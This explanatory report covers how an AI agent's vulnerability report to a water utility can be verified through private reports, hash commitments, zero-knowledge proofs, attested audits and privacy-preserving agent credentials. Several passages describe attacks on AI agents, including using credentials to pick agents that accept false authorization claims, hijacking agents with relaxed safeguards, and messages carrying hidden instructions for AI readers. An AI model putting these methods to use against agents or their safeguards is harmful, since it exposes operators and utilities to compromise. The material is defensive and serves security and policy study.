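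The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use its measures to show that they comply with the law. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Freshfields reports that the code requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The two-sentence report in the signed request to the utility is far shorter, so it is exempt. For most images and recordings, the code asks for at least two kinds of mark. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, concludes that only C2PA currently meets the code's requirement for signed, time-stamped metadata. Signatories also promise to keep a file's existing records, as far as technically feasible,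 when their systems transform it.

Today an investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a text has to try each provider's detector. The February deadline is meant to end this, for example through a shared detection service or a public marker in the content that shows which detector to use. Such a marker would also reduce false alarms, which become more likely with each extra detector tried, as they do when someone tests many relays.

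China has had its own labelling measures since September 2025, and Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent meeting the EU's requirements may still break China's. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, reports that new transparency rules took effect in California in the same week as the EU's.

None of these laws can make a missing mark suspicious, because anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model controls how it picks words and can leave out the watermark, as InfoQ points out.

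## Proving a dangerous finding without handing it over

A signature on the agent's report shows the water utility who is responsible for it, but the duty officer still has to find out whether the flaw exists. A working exploit would prove that it does, but would also be the most dangerous thing the agent could send. The agent has four safer options, listed here from most to least informative.

| Method | What the utility learns | Who else could learn how the attack works |
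|---|---|---|
| Private report | Everything, at once | Anyone who can read the utility's mail |
| Commitment | Nothing at first, and everything after the fix | Everyone, but only after the fix |
| Test by a laboratory that both sides trust | Whether the attack worked | The laboratory |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a certain program has a certain type of flaw | Nobody, from the proof alone |

### Private reports and independent tests

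The agent privately reports the flaw to the utility, or to the company that makes the pump controller, and explains how to reproduce it on a test copy. The steps don't need to take control of anything. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an exploit from a proof of concept, which shows only that somebody can trigger the flaw. If the steps crash a spare controller, the engineers can see the flaw for themselves without receiving a program that opens valves.

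A proof of concept is more dangerous than it used to be, however, because AI models can sometimes turn one into an attack. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model receives a proof of concept, a description of the flaw and the source code, and must write a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at such attacks, succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws. It had two hours for each, and the testers had switched off some security defences. The utility should therefore guard a good report almost as carefully as an exploit.

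A private report also does nothing to make the recipient act. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) explains that publishing a flaw endangers the software's users, but if only the software's maker knows about it, they can ignore it.

If the maker denies the flaw, a laboratory could test the agent's claim:

1. The laboratory sets up a controller with the same software version and stores a new random number where outsiders can't read it.
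2. The agent attacks this controller and returns the number.
3. The laboratory signs a statement with the product, version, date and result.

ExploitGym checks its results in a similar way, which works because nobody can guess a long random number. The utility never has to hold the exploit, but the laboratory can record the attack as it happens, so both sides have to trust the laboratory with a working copy.

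Anthropic has a similar arrangement for open-source software. Six outside security firms reproduce many of its models' findings, and the 94.2 percent confirmation rate comes from their work. But a real flaw may not be serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. A laboratory has the same difficulty judging the severity of a flaw in a pump controller, because the danger depends on who can reach the utility's own controllers over a network.

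### Committing to a secret report

A commitment lets the agent keep its finding secret until the fix is ready and then prove that it had the finding earlier.

1. The agent writes a report, such as "Example PX-4 controller, version 3.2: an overlong message overwrites memory in the alarm log".
2. It generates a long random value, say 128 random bits, which fit in 32 characters.
3. It hashes the random value and the report together and publishes the hash.
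4. After the fix, it publishes the report and the random value. Cryptographers call this opening the commitment.
5. Anyone can hash the two again and compare the result with the published hash.

Nobody can work backwards from a hash to a report, but without the random value, an intruder could hash every likely description and look for a match. Suppose there are 50 controllers on the market, each controller has 20 software versions, each version has 40 components, and flaws come in 25 common types. That allows 50 × 20 × 40 × 25 = 1 million short descriptions. A laptop can hash them all in about a second, and the description whose hash matches is the secret one.

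With the random value added, the intruder has to guess that as well. A computer that tried a trillion values a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all with one description. The agent needs a new random value for each commitment. It has to keep that value safe, because nobody can check the opening without it.

The agent can't switch reports later either. It would need two documents with the same hash, and for a 224-bit hash, the shortest in the SHA-3 family, finding such a pair takes about 2¹¹² attempts. The date is easier to fake because a hash doesn't show when someone calculated it, so somebody other than the agent has to record when it appeared.

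The duty officer can't fix a pump with a hash alone, so it is almost useless to them on the day it arrives. It is more useful alongside a private report to the controller's maker, because the public can later use the hash to check what the agent knew and when.

### The hashes for Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known recent example is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent had no fix yet, so the researchers could describe very few. For some of the others, they published SHA-3 hashes of seven reports and eight demonstrations. Six of these 15 files concern ways for an ordinary user to take over a computer, three concern cryptography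 libraries, and two are attacks on browsers. The other four concern a virtual machine, a phone's lock screen, a way to crash an operating system remotely, and the Linux kernel.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that period ended on 20 August. On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes, including one for a report on a flaw that had become public on the morning of the announcement. There appears to be no public record of Anthropic releasing any of the documents since. The post doesn't give the dates of the private reports, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any document is overdue.

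Anthropic has opened many commitments in a second, much larger set, the ledger on the public dashboard it launched in May. By then it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a structured file containing the project, the type and location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and a hash of the demonstration. The November dashboard gives no total for opened entries, but it lists about 95 public records in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, for findings whose disclosure period has ended. These openings can't be used to check the April commitments, because the ledger uses a different hash function on a different kind of document.

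The fields Anthropic lists don't include a random value. An intruder still probably couldn't guess a typical entry, because they would have to reproduce a long description word for word, along with details such as the time of discovery. But Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, so an entry with few details would be easier to guess. Adding a random value would fix this with almost no effort.

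### What critics could not check

Ten days after the announcement, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared the published examples to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89 percent of 198 flaws, but it hadn't reported how often the model raised false alarms. Without that rate, outsiders couldn't tell whether the examples were typical.

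Anthropic's later figures address only part of this criticism. By November, the outside firms had reviewed about 17 percent of the models' 37,966 candidate findings. Anthropic says the programme prioritises serious flaws, so the reviewed findings aren't a random sample, and the 94.2 percent rate may not hold for the rest.

Other criticisms concern the ledger itself. In June, Garrity (2026) reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day limit, though the company's policy allows extensions. About five months after the announcement, Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202. The ledger's disclosure dates didn't match the days the details appeared, because Anthropic updated the ledger in batches.

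The commitment dates have a similar weakness, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash. To prove that a hash existed on a given day, a critic would need a copy that someone other than Anthropic saved at the time.

### What an opened commitment leaves unproved

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Revealing a file and checking it against its hash rules that out, but a mistaken report would also match its hash, so someone still has to test the flaw.

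An opened report is also weak evidence of which system found the flaw, because a person or a cheaper model could have written it. According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. Mythos Preview may still have found those flaws first, and a flaw is easier to find when someone has already pointed to it.

A publisher could also commit to many guesses and open only the correct ones. Suppose each guess about a future flaw has a 1 percent chance of being right. With 15 guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 14 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁵). With 300, it is 95 percent. A reader who sees a single opened hash can't tell a real finding from one lucky guess out of 300. Guessing works much better with vague predictions than with reports that include exact steps and a working demonstration.

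The remedy is to make every hash visible and count the ones the publisher never opens. Anthropic's ledger does this, since the company keeps every hash and marks the ones it withdraws. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, more than the 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic may withdraw an entry for an innocent reason, such as an edit to the report that changes its hash. But if the company withdraws an entry before revealing the report, readers see only the hash and the date, and can't check the reason. A ledger also can't show hashes that a publisher has posted elsewhere under another name.

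### Proving that an exploit works without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof can establish now that a flaw is real, without requiring the finder to reveal the details later. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw, since fixed, in the FreeBSD operating system. A program accepted up to 400 bytes from an incoming message and copied them into a space with room for 96. The public statement to be proved would be "some message makes this program write outside the space it set aside", and the message would stay secret.

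Cuéllar and colleagues built a tool, Cheesecloth, that turns such statements into proofs:

1. The prover and the verifier agree on the program's source code and the type of flaw.
2. The tool translates the program into instructions for a simple simulated computer. This computer has one marker for an invalid run and another for a flaw.
3. The prover runs the program on the secret exploit and records every step.
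4. The tool produces equations that hold only if each step follows correctly from the last, the run is valid and the flaw marker is on at the end.
5. The prover and the verifier exchange messages until the verifier is convinced that the prover has values that satisfy the equations. The verifier never sees the values.

The researchers tested it on old versions of three real programs. Two were graphics libraries, GRIT and FFmpeg, that wrote outside their allotted memory. The third was OpenSSL, the encryption software whose Heartbleed flaw let strangers read private data from servers. Proving Heartbleed required a new method, because ordinary checking tools warn that a program may leak data, and a verifier wants proof that it does. Some programs were too large for the tool, so the researchers had to divide them up by hand.

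In these tests, the proof was a live exchange that produced no finished file. The duty officer could take part and be convinced, but she couldn't forward the result to the controller's maker, which would need its own exchange.

Newer tools are easier to use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, describes zero-knowledge virtual machines, which can prove that a program written in a common language such as Rust ran correctly. For the pump controller, the agent could write a program that simulates the controller, feeds it the secret attack and outputs only whether the attack overwrote protected memory. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) names two such machines, SP1 and Jolt, and explains that the verifier checks the proof against the public inputs, the output and an identifier of the program, without running the program. If a check inside the program fails, the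 program stops and there is no proof of the expected result. These proofs can be short files that the officer could pass on.

Blockchains suit the method particularly well, because everyone runs the same public software. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), a survey of proof systems for the Ethereum blockchain, describes how a researcher could prove that a series of transactions drains money from a program while publishing only short summaries of the state before and after. A valid proof means that the attack would work on the real blockchain if someone replayed it from the same starting state. A proof about a pump controller would not guarantee that the attack works on the real system, because the utility's settings or firewall might block an attack that works in a simulation.

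The proof systems also have flaws. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how a mistake in a machine's equations can let a dishonest prover forge a proof of a run that never happened, which the verifier accepts with no sign that anything is wrong. The mistakes cluster in unusual cases, such as division by zero or numbers too large for their allotted space. This matters for proofs of exploits because exploits often depend on unusual cases too. For instance, Mythos Preview found an attack on OpenBSD that works by making a number overflow. The compiler that translates the checking program can also introduce errors, in which case the proof is about a different program from the one the utility read.

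### What a zero-knowledge proof still gives away

The proof hides the exploit, but the statement it proves is public. In Cheesecloth's case, that includes the program and the type of flaw. Some methods also reveal an upper limit on how many steps the program ran or how often it repeated a loop, which can hint at how the attack works.

The statement being proved may also reveal where the flaw is. The cost of a proof grows with the number of instructions, so the agent would save money by proving something about the alarm log alone instead of the whole controller. Everyone who saw the statement would then know that the flaw was in the alarm log.

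These hints are worth more to an attacker now than when Cuéllar and colleagues published their tool. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. An attacker who pays for such a search normally risks finding nothing, but a public proof that a particular controller has a memory flaw removes much of that risk.

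It is better for the agent to send a precise proof privately to the people who need it than to make the statement vaguer. If the agent proved only that at least one of 50 controllers has a flaw of at least one of 25 types, an attacker would learn very little, but so would the utility.

Even a precise proof doesn't tell the engineers how to repair the controller. If the utility or the maker is willing to read a private report, writing one takes less work and is more useful. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when the maker refuses to believe the agent, or when a researcher wants to agree on a reward before handing over the details.

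### Proving a test score

When the sender needs to prove a general ability, it can use flaws that are already fixed. ExploitBench, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, contains 41 old flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so once with the same test software. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

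Old flaws are safe to use in a demonstration, but a model may have read about them in training. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview referring to published instructions when they tested it on a few known Linux flaws. New flaws avoid that problem but make the demonstration dangerous again.

A secret test avoids both problems, provided that the auditor doesn't have to show the questions to the developer and the developer doesn't have to show the model to the auditor. An attested audit does this inside a secure enclave, the protected part of a computer whose software outsiders can check:

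1. The auditor and the developer agree on a testing program, and the enclave proves that it has loaded exactly that program.
2. The auditor sends the questions and the developer sends the model, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The program runs the test and releases only the score, with hashes of the model and the questions.
4. The hardware signs the result.

In the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, this added little time to a test. But the signed result doesn't show that the questions were good or that the developer hadn't seen them before. Unless the enclave counts the attempts, the developer could also run the test many times and publish only the best score. Repeated tests can also leak information. If an auditor adds one question and the number of right answers rises from 70 to 71, the auditor learns that the model can answer it, provided that the model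 answers the other questions the same way each time.

Some tests have dangerous answers, such as a missing step in making a pathogen. In 2023 Paul Bricman proposed publishing the questions with only a hash of each answer, a method he called hashmarks. Someone who steals the answer key gets only the hashes, but the tester can still grade a model's answer by hashing it and checking whether it matches the published hash.

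Short answers remain easy to guess. Unlike in a commitment, the random value has to be public, because testers need it to check answers. Test writers can slow guessing by using a deliberately slow hash. If each hash took one second, one computer would need about 11.6 days to try a million possible answers, but a thousand computers would need only about 17 minutes. A slow hash would not protect the answers to four-option questions, since there are only four to try. The method also needs answers with only one correct form, because a right answer in different words produces a different hash.

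### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner can't let them see the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method in *Nature*. It compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

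The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. These counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count beforehand. The owner chooses the starting counts so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. With invented numbers and a target of 1,000:

| Detector | Secret starting count | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
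|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. A genuine warhead gives about 1,000 everywhere, whatever its design, so they learn only that it matches. Totals typically vary by about 32 by chance, so 1,200 is much too high to be chance. The starting counts have to include similar random variation so that the noise doesn't reveal the design.

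A dishonest owner might prepare one set of detectors to suit the reference and another to suit a fake. The inspectors therefore toss a coin to decide which set goes with which object. If the sets are swapped, the totals are wrong and the fraud is obvious. A cheating owner has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping each time, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping ten times in a row. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method with patterns of metal cubes in place of warheads.

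All of this depends on the reference being genuine. If the owner supplies a fake reference and an identical fake warhead, the two will match perfectly. Inspectors might reduce this risk by choosing the reference themselves from missiles already in service, since a country presumably wouldn't arm its missiles with fakes.

The utility needs a trusted reference too. An intruder could write a program with a deliberate flaw, call it the pump software and give a valid proof that the flaw exists, so the officer has to get the hash of the genuine software from its maker and check that the proof refers to that hash. An attested audit has the same weakness if the model in the enclave isn't the one the developer sells.

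### Tying the proof to the sender

All of these methods prove a finding or an ability, but none proves who the sender is unless the proof is also signed. An intruder who sees the agent's hash can publish the same hash and claim the finding, and nobody can tell who has the report until the agent reveals it. A proof in a file is just as easy to copy and send on.

The intruder can copy a proof and sign it with their own key, so adding a signature afterwards isn't enough. The agent should put the company's web address inside the report before hashing it. For a zero-knowledge proof, it can add the company's public key and a new nonce supplied by the utility to the statement, so that the proof is valid only for that key and that exchange. If the company then signs the whole message with the matching private key, the officer can check that the company is presenting the proof, but not who found the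 flaw or what the sender intends.

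## Choosing what a credential reveals

The company's web address is already public, so its agent reveals nothing new by including it in a report to the water utility. A credential can contain much more, such as the exact model and version, the agent's tools and its level of access. Even if these details are true and properly signed, revealing them could help somebody attack the agent.

### What an attacker can learn

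| Fact in the credential | What an attacker can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Model name | What the agent can do, from the developer's published test scores |
| Version | Which known weaknesses the agent has |
| List of tools | What a hijacked agent could do, such as send mail or run programs |
| Permission level | Whether the agent's key is worth stealing |

Developers sometimes publish specific weaknesses of their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Customers need to know this, but an intruder who sees "Mythos 5.1" in a credential learns that falsely claiming permission is worth trying.

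A thief can use permission levels to choose which agent's key to steal. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and only one can reach a system worth $50,000 to a thief. Stealing each key costs $5,000. A thief who can't tell the agents apart gains an average of $50,000 ÷ 40 = $1,250 per theft, which doesn't cover the cost. If every credential states the agent's permission level, the thief can pick the right agent and make $45,000 after paying for the theft.

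Leaving out the version doesn't remove the weakness. An attacker who can question the agent may recognise the model from its answers, or try every known attack. The operator still has to limit what a hijacked agent could do.

### One model with two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as differing only in its more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 versions states that those two models have identical weights.

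A hash of the weights therefore can't distinguish Fable from Mythos. By checking the hash, the utility could confirm which underlying model the agent uses, but not whether safeguards would stop the agent from attacking a pump controller. The name "Mythos" is more useful because it shows the utility that some safeguards are relaxed.

The name is useful to an attacker too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6 percent on a test called CVE Rediscovery, compared with 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Someone who hijacked a Mythos agent might get it to do work that Fable would refuse. They might be detected, since Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

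Product names also don't show which safeguards an agent has. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now offers approved customers three levels of access on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. The first two are also available through other companies' coding tools. An agent that uses "Claude Opus 5.5" may therefore have the usual safeguards or reduced ones. With no safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 percent on CVE Rediscovery, higher than Mythos 5.1. A verifier who assumed that only Mythos agents had relaxed safeguards could badly underestimate what an Opus 5.5 agent can do.

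A credential should state the property that matters, such as "cybersecurity safeguards on" or "cybersecurity safeguards relaxed, for testing pump software only". This is more precise than the product name and gives an attacker less to look up. The developer would have to sign the statement, because the operator has a reason to misstate its access level. An enclave could also attest some properties, as in PAL\*M. The statement should name the agent's public key and expire soon, since the operator's access may change.

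### How quickly a group shrinks

Suppose a laboratory has evaluated 40 agents and gives each a credential that proves only that it is one of the 40. A verifier who tried to guess which agent it was dealing with would be right one time in 40. Adding two harmless-looking facts changes this completely:

| What the credential states | Agents that fit |
|---|---|
| One of 40 evaluated agents | 40 |
| The same, and it runs in Europe (one in four) | 10 |
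| The same, and its model came out in March (one in ten) | 1 |

If the agents are spread evenly over regions and months, 40 × ¼ × ⅒ = 1 agent matches both facts. If they were spread at random, about one other agent would match on average, and 37 percent of the time none would. To keep 40 candidates after disclosing both facts, the laboratory would need to have evaluated 1,600 agents.

An agent's behaviour also shrinks the group of agents it could be. If only three of the 40 agents ever look for flaws in industrial software, a report about a flaw in a pump controller must come from one of those three, even before anyone reads the credential.

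### Four ways to reveal less

| Technique | What the verifier learns | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Everything in the credential it receives, and nothing from the others | What it signed, but not where the agent uses it, unless the verifier contacts the issuer |
| Selective disclosure | The fields that the agent chooses to show | The same as with separate credentials |
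| Group signature | That some member of the group signed | Which member signed, if the issuer also holds the key for unmasking |
| Anonymous credential with a rate limit | That an approved agent is within its limit | Which agents have credentials, but not where they use them |

The agent might carry separate credentials, one that names its operator and another that permits it to test a product, and show the second only to the product's owner. Each credential needs its own key pair, because verifiers could link two credentials that contained the same public key. But separate keys let two agents cheat by pooling their credentials, with one supplying a safety evaluation and the other a permission. A verifier who needs both credentials should ask for proof that they belong to the same agent.

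Selective disclosure lets the agent show part of a single credential. Ramil and colleagues call the part it shows in a given setting its profile, and note that disclosing everything can be dangerous. A simple version uses hashes in the same way as a commitment:

1. The issuer adds a different random value to each field, such as the operator, the evaluation and the model version, and hashes each field with its random value.
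2. It signs the list of hashes and gives the agent the list, the fields and the random values.
3. The agent sends the utility the signed list, together with the operator field and its random value.
4. The utility checks the signature, hashes the operator field with its random value, and finds the result in the list.

The other fields stay hidden, but the agent sends the same list and signature every time, so verifiers can use them to recognise the agent. More advanced schemes use a zero-knowledge proof that the agent has a valid signature on the fields. The proof looks different each time, so verifiers can't use it to link the agent's visits. Otsuka and colleagues call this property transaction unlinkability.

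A zero-knowledge proof can also hide the value of a field while proving something about it. In an example from American Express's *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026), an agent proves that it may spend a certain amount without revealing its full budget, which the seller could use in bargaining.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype in which an agent proves that its plan and private attributes satisfy a policy. The verifier sees a hash of the plan, a nonce, a time and the agent's identifier. Producing the 805-byte proof took about 0.35 seconds and checking it took about 0.31, both including the time to start the program. No outsider has audited the prototype. Because the identifier is visible, a verifier can recognise an agent that returns with the same one. A valid proof also doesn't show that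 the agent will carry out the plan it committed to.

A group signature scheme has one public key for the whole group and a different private key for each member. The utility can confirm that one of the 40 evaluated agents signed a report, but it can't tell which one, or whether the same agent signed two reports. Usually a group manager holds another key that can reveal which member made a signature.

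An anonymous credential with a rate limit lets a service restrict how often each agent acts without learning which agent is acting. If the utility accepts five reports a day from each agent, the agent's software calculates a tag for each report from a secret in its credential, the utility's name, the date and a number from 1 to 5. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the tag correctly from a valid credential. The utility rejects repeated tags, and a sixth report would repeat one because it would have to reuse a number. The tags look random, so the utility can't tell whether five reports came from one agent or from five.

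*Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a cryptographic design for such credentials and a protocol for issuing them. The limit of five reports a day applies to each credential, so an operator with 1,000 credentials could send 5,000 reports a day.

All of these techniques need an issuer that the verifier trusts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials and nothing comparable to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encryption. A little-known issuer would also be bad for privacy, because if it had certified only three agents, its name would reveal that the agent was one of those three.

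### A national scheme from issue to check

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that hides an agent's owner from the services the agent uses. The system's builders and operators wrote the paper before the public launch, which they expected between July and September 2026, so it contains no measurements of real use.

The system issues a credential as follows:

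1. A person proves their identity, including by a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The service sends a confirmation and a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, another government body. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same person.
3. The Center gives the person a digital identifier. The person installs the Center's connector software and registers the agent's public key.
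4. The Center issues a credential that links the agent's key to the person's identifier.

When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, the connector creates a new proof that the agent belongs to a verified person. The proof leaves out the person's name, reference number and identifier. The service checks the proof, rejects it if the credential has been revoked, and keeps a record. A person needs only one identity check, but has to register each new agent's key.

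| Who | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The service | The agent's address and what it did there | Who owns the agent |
| State Information Center | Which agents have the same owner | The owner's name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The name behind the reference number | Which agents the person owns |

A thief who stole the records of any one of these three would not find an agent listed with its owner's name. But the agent has the same address everywhere, so services can combine their records into a profile of it. As He and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that books one household's appointments also reveals its owner through that work.

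If the utility received a report with such a credential, the officer would know that a verified person was behind the agent but not whom to call. The scheme suits private individuals better than the AI company, whose identity is already public.

### Blocking an agent that looks like all the others

Hiding an agent's identity makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what it does. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes the opposite danger, that audit records can be used to track an agent across services and build a detailed profile. The paper presents selective disclosure and anonymous credentials as a way forward, but says they will probably be hard to combine with existing standards and regulations.

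Suppose one of the 40 agents starts sending the utility false reports. If the agents' credentials are indistinguishable, the utility can't block that agent without blocking the other 39, and it can't find out who is responsible.

A rate limit reduces the damage. If the 39 honest agents send one report each per day and the dishonest one sends 100, only 28 percent of the reports are honest. With a limit of five reports a day per agent, 39 of the 44 reports are honest, or 89 percent. The limit doesn't help when a single message can do the harm.

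Another compromise is an identifier that stays the same at one site but differs between sites. The utility could then block the agent or keep a record of its good behaviour, while other sites would not recognise it. This works only if the operator can't easily get a new identifier, so the issuer could derive the identifier from something an operator has only one of, such as a company registration.

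In the Chinese system, a service can block an agent but not its owner, who can register another agent. The Center can cut off all of an owner's agents without learning the owner's name, but its rules allow this only on a formal request from an authorized government agency. He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch". They have not settled which agencies may use it or how an owner could appeal.

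### Who can unmask an agent

Under revocable anonymity, an agent's owner stays hidden unless someone with the power to reveal the name uses it. A group manager could hold that power alone. In the Chinese system, a legal authority has to obtain the reference number from the Center and then the matching name from the Ministry. A threshold scheme divides a cryptographic key among several holders, so that revealing the name requires, for example, any three of five.

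To compare these arrangements, suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable for a proper one.

| Who must agree | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two agencies | 1% | 19% |
| Any three of five holders | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The threshold scheme does best on both counts, but only if the holders act independently. If one government appoints all five and can put pressure on them, they may all give in together, and the risk of an improper unmasking could be close to 10 percent again.

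He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better than their own. They used two agencies because the Ministry's existing service worked that way, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding it. Nothing technical stops either agency from answering an improper request, and a state that can compel both can identify any owner. The system doesn't notify the owner. Each agency can log its own part, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs, which makes widespread abuse harder to detect.

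The power to unmask may also spread from serious crimes to minor offences and civil disputes. It may not catch serious criminals, who can pay someone else to register agents for them. Because the identity check happens only once, one paid stand-in could register any number of agents. Victims also can't find out who harmed them unless the authorities agree to act. This would be even harder for a victim abroad, since no agreement between countries yet covers agent identities.

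He and colleagues reply that if nobody could ever trace an agent, its owner would have immunity. But they consider the design appropriate only where owners have more to fear from companies than from the state, and where courts credibly constrain the state. They decline to judge whether China meets either condition. An owner who fears the state has little reason to rely on the system until somebody answers those questions.

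### Disclosing only what a decision needs

An operator can choose what to disclose by listing the decisions the verifier has to make and the facts each decision depends on. The credential should leave out any fact that wouldn't affect those decisions.

| The utility's decision | Fact to disclose | Fact to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to call about the report | The company's web address and telephone number | The engineer who started the task |
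| Whether the owner allowed the testing | The signed permission, with its scope and end date | The agent's other permissions |
| Whether to accept another report today | That the agent is within its limit | A serial number that other sites could recognise |
| Whether to let the agent test a spare controller | The results of a test for resistance to hijacking, and whether its cybersecurity safeguards are relaxed | The exact model version and full list of tools |

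The agent can disclose this information in stages. The utility will consider lending it a spare controller only after reading the report, so the agent can withhold the facts in the last row until then. The officer doesn't need the model's name to decide whether to test the reported flaw. Even Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, so a good report doesn't imply that the agent has special access.

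This rule can withhold a fact that nobody needs at the time but an investigator needs later. If the agent damages the spare controller, for example, the exact version may help to explain why. The company can include a commitment to the version in the credential and reveal the version only if there is an investigation. The commitment needs a random value, because otherwise someone could identify the version by testing each one on the short list of possibilities. The company could still refuse to reveal the version, but the utility would know which company had refused.

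## Dealing with an agent that cannot prove who it is

An agent can disclose facts in stages only if it has a credential that the verifier can check, and most agents that write to the water utility in late 2026 won't have one. Signing is voluntary, and many organisations have barely started on agent identity. In August, PYMNTS reported that the US intelligence community's chief information officer planned to begin testing identity-management tools in the autumn. The duty officer therefore needs a way to handle messages from senders she may never identify.

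### What to do with the message

1. Grant nothing on the strength of the message. The sender gets no access, payment or staff names, and no hint about whether a code it quoted is correct.
2. Separate the information from its sender. "Version 3.2 of the pump software has a flaw in its alarm log" is true or false whoever wrote it. "You can trust our repair program" depends entirely on who wrote it.
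3. Check the information independently, on the utility's own equipment or with the company that makes the controller.
4. Contact the claimed operator through an address found elsewhere, such as an existing contract or a website the officer already knows.
5. Keep the evidence: the whole message with its headers and attachments, the time it arrived, and the server logs from that day.
6. Change any secret that the message contained.

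Saving the evidence and changing secrets shouldn't wait for the operator's reply, which may take days. If the message contained the correct panel code, an intruder may already be reading the utility's email. Emailing the new code to staff would give it to the intruder too, so the officer should pass it on by telephone or in person.

She should also keep the message away from the utility's own AI agents, because it may contain hidden instructions for them. A person can read it first as plain text, on a computer with no connection to the pumps.

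When the officer calls the company, she should give the time and the address at which the message arrived and ask what it was about, rather than read out the report and ask whether the company sent it. A busy employee might say yes without checking, and if the report came from somebody else, she would have told another organisation about an unfixed flaw. If the company names the alarm log, it almost certainly knows about the report. If it can't find the message, she can send a hash of the text for the company to compare with its records, though the hashes will differ if a mail program changed even one character on the way.

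### Fixing the flaw without finding the sender

If the company never replies, the officer can use the utility's public reporting page to ask the sender for steps that reproduce the flaw. Engineers can then try the steps on a spare controller.

If the steps work, the engineers have confirmed the flaw without needing the sender's name, and they don't need it to get the flaw fixed either. They report the flaw to the controller's maker, using the telephone number in the purchase contract. The maker writes a fix and distributes it like any other update. In the meantime, the utility can block outside connections to the alarm log.

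If the steps don't work, the flaw may still exist, since the spare controller might have different settings from the one the sender tested. The maker is better able to check. Whether or not the steps work, the engineers should search the live controllers' logs for signs of an intrusion.

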